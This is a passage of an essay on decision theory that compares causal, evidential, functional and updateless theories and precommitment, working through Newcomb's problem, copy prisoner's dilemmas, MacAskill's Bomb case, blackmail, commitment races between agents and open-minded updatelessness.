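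Even if the Binding Principle were true, it would be an awkward defence of CDT because it helps EDT more. Critics ask why CDT agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem if they are so rational. One reply is that EDT agents end up poorer in other cases, such as a baseball example that Meacham takes from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win it.

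If the predictor tells an EDT agent that she will win, she bets on the Red Sox because she will win $2 rather than $1. If told that she will lose, she still bets on the Red Sox because she will lose only $1. She can expect to finish $7 down. A CDT agent ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 up.

An EDT agent that could bind itself before the announcements would also bet on the Yankees every time, so under the Binding Principle this case doesn't count against EDT. Newcomb's problem still counts against CDT, because the predictor could make the prediction before the agent is born, and so before it can bind itself. The copy prisoner's dilemma counts against CDT for the same reason if the copies separated before either could commit. Using the Binding Principle to defend CDT therefore weakens the case against EDT.

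The Binding Principle would also excuse CDT for sometimes ranking another rule above itself. Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 when a decision rule is "self-recommending", meaning that it ranks following itself among the best strategies. Meacham shows that CDT isn't self-recommending in Satan's Apple, even for an agent whose preferences never change and who expects to follow CDT. By CDT's own standard, she would do better to follow a rule that made her stop after a hundred pieces. If she can bind herself, she gets this result while following CDT, so the conflict disappears. If she can't, CDT still fails to recommend itself, and this counts against it unless we accept the Binding Principle.

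### Keeping a plan without being bound

Another response is to change the theory so that an agent doesn't need binding acts. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, the view that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when another act has come to look better. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some focus on whether it is rational not to reconsider. Others distinguish evaluating an action from evaluating a way of deliberating, and argue that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even against your present preferences.

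A resolute agent that decides on Monday to cooperate will cooperate on Friday, and so will its copy. It doesn't have to rewrite anything, but it isn't following CDT, because it turns down an available act with better causal consequences. If it ranks plans by their causal consequences, it has to make the plan before it is copied, just as a CDT agent has to commit by then. Otherwise it will plan to defect and carry out that plan.

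Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, doesn't require an earlier plan. The agent considers complete strategies, each of which specifies an act for every decision problem she might face. She finds the strategy that looks best from her initial standpoint and performs the act it specifies for her present problem. The value of a strategy *S* is

CoEU(*S*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *S*) · *iu*(*w*)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds *w*, *ic*(*w* : *S*) is her initial credence in *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*, and *iu*(*w*) is the utility she initially gives to *w*. The supposition can be evidential or causal, so there are two versions of the theory. Either way, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. Eve may therefore stop eating the apple although she never committed to stopping.

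One might object that an agent should use her current credences instead of her initial ones. Meacham replies that a strategy can specify different acts for different current credences, so she still uses what she has learned. If the objection is that she can reasonably act only by maximising expected utility by her current credences, it assumes the standard theory he is questioning.

It is less clear which credences count as initial. Meacham thinks it is arbitrary to use the first credences the agent actually had, and prefers the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence. UDT needs a similar choice of prior. Cohesive decision theory also gives some strange advice. It recommends that an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar go there and not drink, even if she expects to give in to temptation, because it ranks strategies by how good it would be to follow them and ignores the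 chance that she won't follow them.

Cohesive decision theory, like UDT, chooses strategies from a prior standpoint. Its evidential version cooperates with a copy, but its causal version still defects, because your following a strategy on Friday has no causal effect on what the copy does.

Meacham briefly describes an extension that looks more promising, in which you find the best assignment of strategies to all possible agents and then do your part in it. The causal version also fails for selfish copies. The best assignment for you has you defecting while your copy cooperates, which gives you 5. Your copy ranks the assignments by its own payoff and prefers the one in which it defects and you cooperate, so you both defect and get 1. You would cooperate only if the theory ruled out assigning different acts to two runs of the same program on the same input.

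### The great commitment

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 post, Schmied accepts the usual account of rational choice and treats FDT's advice as a separate subject called "commitment theory". Decision theory would study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study how to force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied invites readers to make the "great commitment", which is to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to doing.

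Schmied considers it tautologically good to make this commitment, and thinks that anyone who does so becomes an FDT agent in practice, without having to believe anything odd about changing the past. In a version of the Bomb case, for example, the great commitment requires you to take a box that you can see contains a live bomb. But Schmied doesn't fully endorse the proposal, and thinks that nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions in the end.

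In the comments, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran defended a similar division. He thinks CDT correctly identifies the rational act and FDT correctly identifies the rational decision algorithm. In his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act, as people naively expect it to. He compared this with the conflict between act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its results, and rule utilitarianism, which judges the rules people follow.

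A commenter whom Schmied addressed as Wei, evidently Wei Dai, thought this division conceded too much. The commenter argued that what is rational is part of what we should do, so it makes little sense to accept that we should make ourselves irrational before ruling out a more elegant account on which we should always be rational. Yudkowsky objected that a CDT agent that makes a grand commitment becomes Son-of-CDT, which isn't an FDT agent. He also denied that FDT evaluates algorithms as if one could intervene to change them. On his account, an FDT agent treats its algorithm as fixed and considers what that algorithm should output.

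The great commitment also may not be a precommitment. When a commenter worried about locking in a bad commitment, Schmied replied that it was deliberately vague, and that anyone who later found that it required something crazy could decide they had never meant that. This makes the commitment safer, but the agent must still decide later what it requires. A CDT agent interpreting it on Friday could decide that it had never meant to cooperate when defecting was better by *p* + 1. An agent that interprets it faithfully must already be willing to choose by the updateless standard. So making the great commitment looks more like adopting a new decision theory than avoiding the need for one.

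Schmied also came to agree with a commenter that cooperating with a copy doesn't require the great commitment, which is useful for dealing with your own past and future selves. To cooperate with similar agents, you only need the right account of what would happen if you acted differently, and Schmied thinks ordinary EDT is enough for that.

### Why updatelessness makes no difference against a copy

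MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, reach the same conclusion more formally. In a mechanised causal graph, every variable has an extra node for the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism behind an agent's decision *D* is its decision rule *R*, which specifies what it does for each thing it might observe. In this framework, each decision theory calculates expected utility, E[*U*], in a different way:

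- An EDT agent calculates E[*U* | *D*, observations], treating its act as evidence.
- A CDT agent calculates E[*U* | do(*D*), observations], where "do" means setting the act by intervention.
- An FDT agent calculates E[*U* | do(*R*)], setting its whole decision rule and ignoring what it has observed. Its graph also has arrows for logical dependence.

The theories therefore differ in two ways. One is whether the agent is updateless, meaning that it chooses a whole rule without conditioning on its observations. The other is whether it relies on evidence, physical causes or logical dependence. Two options for the first and three for the second give six theories.

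| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb with transparent boxes | Copy prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

When the boxes are transparent, being updateless does the work of a precommitment. The predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and fills the second box if it expects you to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that would take both averages $11,000. If it could first bind itself to taking one box when it sees the million, it would average $990,010. An updateless agent gets the same average without having bound itself. (The updateless CDT agent succeeds in both Newcomb problems because the graph has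 a causal arrow from its decision rule to the prediction.)

In the copy prisoner's dilemma, each kind of theory gives the same answer whether or not it is updateless. MacDermott and colleagues say this holds for the twin version of any normal-form game, a game in which each player makes one choice that doesn't depend on any observation. A policy assigns an act to each possible observation, so if there is nothing to observe, choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. An updateless agent also has no new information to ignore.

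Whether a causal reasoner cooperates with its copy depends on how it thinks the copy's act is related to its own. In the physical graph, arrows run from the shared source code to both players' decision rules. Intervening on the agent's own rule leaves the copy's rule unchanged, so the agent defects even if it is updateless. In the logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the copy's, because both come from the same code. Setting the agent's rule then sets both, so the agent cooperates. UDT does this when it counts every place where the same procedure runs.

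An agent can also reach cooperation without counting instances. DiGiovanni, in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, shares the intuition that you should cooperate with an exact copy, but denies that this is an argument for thinking of yourself as an algorithm. You could think of yourself as one physical agent, use EDT, and cooperate because your act is evidence about the copy's. So the copy prisoner's dilemma is a reason to let your prediction of the copy's act depend on how you act, but it doesn't settle whether evidence or logic should justify that dependence.

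EDT has a practical advantage because an agent can learn what it needs by watching similar agents. A CDT agent can in principle learn from an experiment that assigns acts at random. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what follows from a logical intervention. This hardly matters for exact copies, whose outputs obviously match, but matters much more for near-copies.

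The graphs also show why a commitment on Monday works even though being updateless doesn't help. The commitment rewrites the source code that both decision rules come from, so it changes both players' acts even in the purely physical graph. This has the same effect as counting both instances, and the agent needs the binding only to stop its own causal reasoning from undoing the change on Friday. Updateless CDT fails for the same reason as a commitment made on Thursday, because each affects only one of the two rules.

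### The cost of committing case by case

Yudkowsky and Soares complain that an agent that relies on precommitments must foresee each dilemma and use resources to prepare for it, whereas an agent that follows their theory, FDT, needs no preparation. Meacham claims that cohesive decision theory has a similar advantage over McClennen's proposal, because cohesive agents need no willpower, foresight or earlier commitments.

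Precommitment may take a lot of resources even if each commitment takes few. Suppose an agent might face any of 1,000 kinds of dilemma, each with a probability of one in a thousand. In each of them, having committed would gain it 2 units, as in the copy prisoner's dilemma, and writing each commitment takes 0.01 units. Each commitment has an expected gain of 0.002 units, so the agent should write none of them. But it will face one of these dilemmas on average, so it loses 2 units in expectation by being unprepared. A single rule that covered all of them would be worth adopting if it took less than 2 units.

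The complaint about resources is therefore much weaker against a general commitment. Such a commitment also requires less foresight, because the agent only has to realise that some situations reward commitment, without knowing which ones it will face. But it must still realise this before someone copies it.

FDT also requires foresight, because somebody has to think of the theory and build it into the agent. For an artificial agent, much of that foresight is the designer's job. When a dilemma arises, the agent must also work out where else its decision function runs and which output is best overall. An agent with a stored commitment only has to look up the answer, which may take less computation if it meets the same simple dilemma often.

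The complaint about foresight still creates a problem for the claim that the agent hasn't changed decision theories. An agent with one narrow commitment still follows CDT in nearly everything it does, but it is unprepared for dilemmas it didn't foresee. Adopting a general rule would prepare it for them, but it would then stop choosing acts by their causal consequences wherever the rule requires something else.

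## What an unbreakable commitment can cost

The 2013 commenter assumed that an agent able to rewrite itself can make precommitments as strong as it likes. A strong precommitment helps on Friday, when the agent's own causal reasoning would otherwise lead it to break the commitment. But if the commitment is unbreakable, the agent must keep it even when it has good reasons to break it, including any it learns after Monday.

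### How strong the commitment needs to be

A bond of 2.5 units is enough to make a CDT agent cooperate with a copy of itself, so the commitment needn't be very strong. A stronger one makes a difference only when the agent would lose more than 2.5 units by keeping it.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that both instances learn on Friday that a saboteur has rigged the "cooperate" button so that whoever presses it loses 100 units.

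| Commitment made on Monday | No sabotage | Sabotage | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unbreakable | 3 | −97 | 1 |
| Breakable by forfeiting 2.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 2.91 |

The unbreakable commitment is no better than having none, because the risk of a rare disaster cancels its whole gain. The agent could have written an exception for rigged buttons, but only if it had thought of them on Monday. A UDT agent doesn't need a separate exception, because its policy can be to defect if it learns of sabotage, but its prior must include sabotage.

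A breakable commitment isn't always enough, though. Some situations reward only an agent that would keep its commitment at enormous cost.

### The Bomb case

The best-known example comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which asks you to choose between two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion simulated you, and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice or predict you again.

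Let *D* be the dollar loss you would consider as bad as burning to death. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left even if you see a bomb has an expected cost of *D* divided by a trillion trillion. If *D* is a trillion dollars, that is a trillionth of a dollar. A policy of taking Right costs $100. But once you see the bomb, taking Left costs *D*, while taking Right still costs $100.

FDT and UDT use the first comparison and recommend Left. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain of your situation and of what each act would bring, you should choose the act with the highest utility. He considers FDT's recommendation here much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT.

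Abram Demski, a researcher who works on UDT, replied in the comments that taking Left is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. He thinks a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. Nearly everyone disposed to take Left finds no bomb and saves $100. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) also defends FDT, on the grounds that you and the predictor both depend on your decision procedure.

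These replies explain why the policy is a good one to have, but they don't give the unlucky agent a reason to value it more than her life unless she already accepts that she should choose according to her prior. MacAskill, much like Easwaran, prefers to judge acts and dispositions separately, so an act can be wrong even if it results from the best disposition to have.

Bomb is as much a problem for precommitment as for UDT. If someone offers a CDT agent an unbreakable commitment to take Left before the predictor runs her simulation, the agent will accept. In the rare case where the predictor errs, the agent burns as a UDT agent would, but thinks it is making a mistake. Adding an exception for certain death would have cost the agent $100, because the predictor would have foreseen it taking Right. If she made her prediction before the agent could commit, the agent pays $100 and lives, so the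 cutoff that hurts CDT in Newcomb's problem protects it from the worst outcome here.

The case also leaves out a detail that can change UDT's answer. A commenter under MacAskill's critique asked what the simulated version of you sees. If it sees a bomb, the calculation above is correct. If it sees an empty box, the prediction concerns only what you do when there is no bomb, and UDT recommends planning to take Left if it is empty and Right if it isn't. The predictor will foresee Left and leave the bomb out. If she errs and puts it in, you will take Right, pay $100 and survive.

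The stated error rate is also hard to believe. The bomb might be there whatever your policy, perhaps because someone else planted it and forged the note. If *D* is $10 million, taking Right is the better policy whenever you think the probability of this is above one in 100,000. A UDT agent with ordinary doubts would therefore pay the $100, but an agent that bound itself while trusting the official figure could no longer act on such doubts.

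### Refusing to pay blackmailers

Threats create the same conflict between policy and act. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. Paying him $1 would save you from ruin, and you are sure you will never be in a similar situation again. The post argues that of course you should pay, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed.

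Whether refusing is the better policy depends on how often the blackmailer errs. Suppose she demands $1 and ruin would cost you $1 million. She always blackmails people who would pay, and she blackmails people who would refuse with probability *e*. A policy of refusing costs $1,000,000*e* on average and a policy of paying costs $1, so refusing is better only if *e* is below one in a million. If she demands $100,000 instead, refusing is better whenever *e* is below 10 percent. A UDT agent that knows these numbers will give in to some threats, while an agent bound never to pay will accept ruin rather than pay $1, even if the blackmailer often errs. As Retro Blackmail showed, binding yourself deters a blackmailer only if her prediction takes your commitment into account.

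*On Functional Decision Theory* suggests pride as an alternative. A CDT agent that would rather be ruined than submit will refuse without any commitment, and blackmailers who know this will leave it alone. But the agent will refuse a $1 demand only if it values its pride at nearly $1 million. Like the commitment, pride that strong will make the agent accept ruin if a blackmailer misjudges it.

### Racing to commit

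A blackmailer can also bind herself, by making it impossible to back down from her threat. If you can both bind yourselves, each of you has a reason to do it first. The standard model is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **You drive on** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

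If you throw your steering wheel out of the window and the other driver sees it, she will swerve, since swerving gets her −1 and crashing gets her −10. You then get 0, the best payoff in the game. If she has already thrown out hers, you have to swerve.

Kokotajlo (2019) generalises this in *The Commitment Races problem*. He describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to any credible threat unless they have a reputation to protect. An agent yields to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, so who counts as committing "first" can depend on who has learned what about whom rather than on who committed earlier.

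The danger is that both drivers commit before either learns what the other has done. Let *x* be the probability you assign to the other driver committing early. If you commit, you get −10 for crashing if she has also committed and 0 for winning if she hasn't, so your expected payoff is −10*x*. If you wait, you swerve and get −1 if she has committed. Suppose that if neither of you has committed, you both swerve and get −0.5 each. Waiting is then worth −0.5 − 0.5*x*, so committing is better when *x* is below 1/19, or about 5 percent.

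If both drivers put *x* at 4 percent, each expects −0.4 from committing and −0.52 from waiting, so both commit and both get −10. Each made the best choice given its estimate, but both estimates were wrong because the other driver was reasoning the same way.

A CDT agent that commits before it is copied doesn't have this problem, because it won't commit both copies to driving on. Its copies swerve, as UDT copies do. Commitment races are a danger between agents that differ, or between copies that can no longer make one commitment for both.

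Kokotajlo argues that the race to commit first pushes even intelligent agents to commit before they have thought enough to foresee the crash and choose something better. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by moving early. He suggests that artificial agents might do worse than people, who seldom carry out devastating threats, because software can bind itself by altering its code, may make more credible threats, and may have less of a reputation to lose.

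He gives milder examples from real life. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks how badly this would have gone if she had been able to commit to it. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he couldn't actually commit to anything at the time.

### Rival ideas of a fair share

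A commitment to resist bullying can also start a fight if the two sides disagree about what counts as bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who demands too much. One judges fairness by Nash's bargaining solution and the other by Kalai and Smorodinsky's, and when they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

The shared commitment would face this problem if it had to say how to divide the gains from cooperating. Suppose you and another agent can divide 10 units, but she can use at most 6, and you both get nothing if you don't agree. Nash's rule chooses the division where the product of the two shares is largest, so you each get 5. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, so you get 6.25 and she gets 3.75. If you have bound yourself to the second rule and she has bound herself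 to the first, you demand 6.25 and she demands 5. These demands add up to 11.25, which is 1.25 more than is available, so you both refuse and get nothing.

Program games also have many equilibria, but their players can at least read each other's programs. With precommitment, each side may have fixed its rule long before it knew the other existed.

The 2013 commenter's sentence is less dangerous than these examples suggest. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents with incompatible wordings get 1 each, which is no worse than if neither had committed. Adding a clause that promised to punish outsiders could leave them worse off.

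An agent can also make its refusals proportionate. Suppose you ask for 6.25, and she accepts with a probability just below 0.8. You average slightly less than 5, so you gain nothing by asking for more than she thinks fair. She averages about 3. This wastes about a fifth of the total on average, whereas always refusing would waste all of it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until the ASI had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The post now claims only that if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, its solution stops the overlap from escalating into disaster.

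Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of the delay, each side confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make its choice depend on the others' choices. Two drivers who had both announced they would drive on could then back out. But agents might start racing to set their conditions for withdrawing first, and the delay doesn't help against an agent that has already bound itself in some other way.

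In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a conflict that leave neither side worse off, however they would have bargained without the change. For example, the drivers might arrange for a scrape worth −4 to replace any crash, while still bargaining as if a crash were worth −10. If either driver became bolder because a collision was now less harmful, the guarantee would fail.

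### Whether UDT escapes the race

A UDT agent doesn't have to bind itself because it already acts as if it had committed at the start, so UDT might seem to avoid the race. This helps against an opponent that reacts to what it learns, since the agent's policy of driving on can make that opponent swerve.

When two different UDT agents meet, however, each chooses its policy using a prior it held before learning about the other. If both priors put the chance of meeting a committed driver at 4 percent, both agents drive on and crash, just like the agents that threw out their steering wheels. Each wants to settle its policy before the other does, so they compete to decide with the least information.

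Defenders of UDT reply that a UDT agent has no reason to avoid information. It can learn anything and then follow the policy that looked best under its prior, even if that means ignoring what it has learned. This is correct, but the prior still determines which facts should influence the agent. In Chicken, an agent that always swerves when the other drives on will never crash, but any opponent that foresees this will drive on. An agent that drives on whatever the other does can't be exploited this way, but it crashes into any opponent that does the same. The better policy depends on which opponents exist, and the prior may be wrong about that.

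The agent also cannot learn everything first and then decide what to use. That decision would depend on what the agent had learned, so its opponent could again influence it.

Thinking raises the same difficulty as observing, because an agent that works out that its opponent will drive on has a reason to swerve. One compromise, policy selection, has the agent choose a policy quickly and keep to it while thinking further. The policy can be to wait. This works for many problems with a single agent, but it relies on beliefs formed in a hurry. Logical induction, a leading theory of uncertainty about mathematics, guarantees almost nothing about the quality of early beliefs. Against another agent, policy selection is also harder than choosing an act, because the agent must choose a whole policy with less time to think.

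A different compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. The agent can then think as long as it likes without departing from its own standard. It still pays in the ordinary counterfactual mugging, but it refuses if Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin and the agent has already calculated that digit. It could also lose to a stubborn opponent that settled its policy before doing any calculations. Being able to think safely may be worth doing worse in these cases.

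### Revising the prior

A prior can misjudge a possibility or omit it. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study agents that think of something relevant only after settling on a policy.

In their version of Chicken, a predictor foresees Alice's policy and moves first. As before, winning is worth 0, swerving while the other drives on is worth −1, and crashing is worth −10. If Alice always drives on, a normal predictor will swerve. But there may be "crazy" predictors, who drive on no matter what. If the predictor is crazy with probability *c*, always driving on is worth −10*c* on average. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor drives on, both kinds will drive on, and she gets −1. So she should be willing to swerve if *c* is above one tenth.

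Suppose Alice has never considered that a predictor might be crazy, so she plans to drive on whatever happens. Then the predictor drives on, which she had thought impossible, and she realises that he may be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent would stick to its original plan, whereas an open-minded one would ask what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start, then follow the best policy still available under that revised prior. If Alice decides that *c* should have been one half, driving on is worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

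Alice is correcting the prior she should have used to choose her policy, rather than updating in the ordinary way by treating the predictor's move as evidence about which kind of predictor he is.

A normal predictor can take advantage of Alice's open-mindedness. He drives on to make her think of crazy predictors, and she swerves and loses 1. If she had been closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow can't always both follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation. They consider a variant that doesn't revise its policy when revising would make it exploitable. But under this variant Alice would drive on, at an expected loss of 5, so they prefer the version that is sometimes exploited.

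A CDT agent could add a similar provision to Monday's commitment, requiring it to do whatever it should have committed to on Monday if it had already had all the ideas it has had since. This would protect it from some unforeseen disasters, like the rigged button. But as with the great commitment, the agent would still have to work out on Friday what the provision required, and its opponents would have a reason to plant ideas that suited them.

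*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also supports open-mindedness. It begins with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega tosses a coin once, then repeatedly asks for payment based on that result. An agent that never revised its prior would keep paying as long as Omega kept offering the same terms.

Macé and colleagues don't settle when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded. One possible reason to do so is that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make the policy a more effective commitment. Two open-minded agents that both noticed this could then race to become closed-minded.
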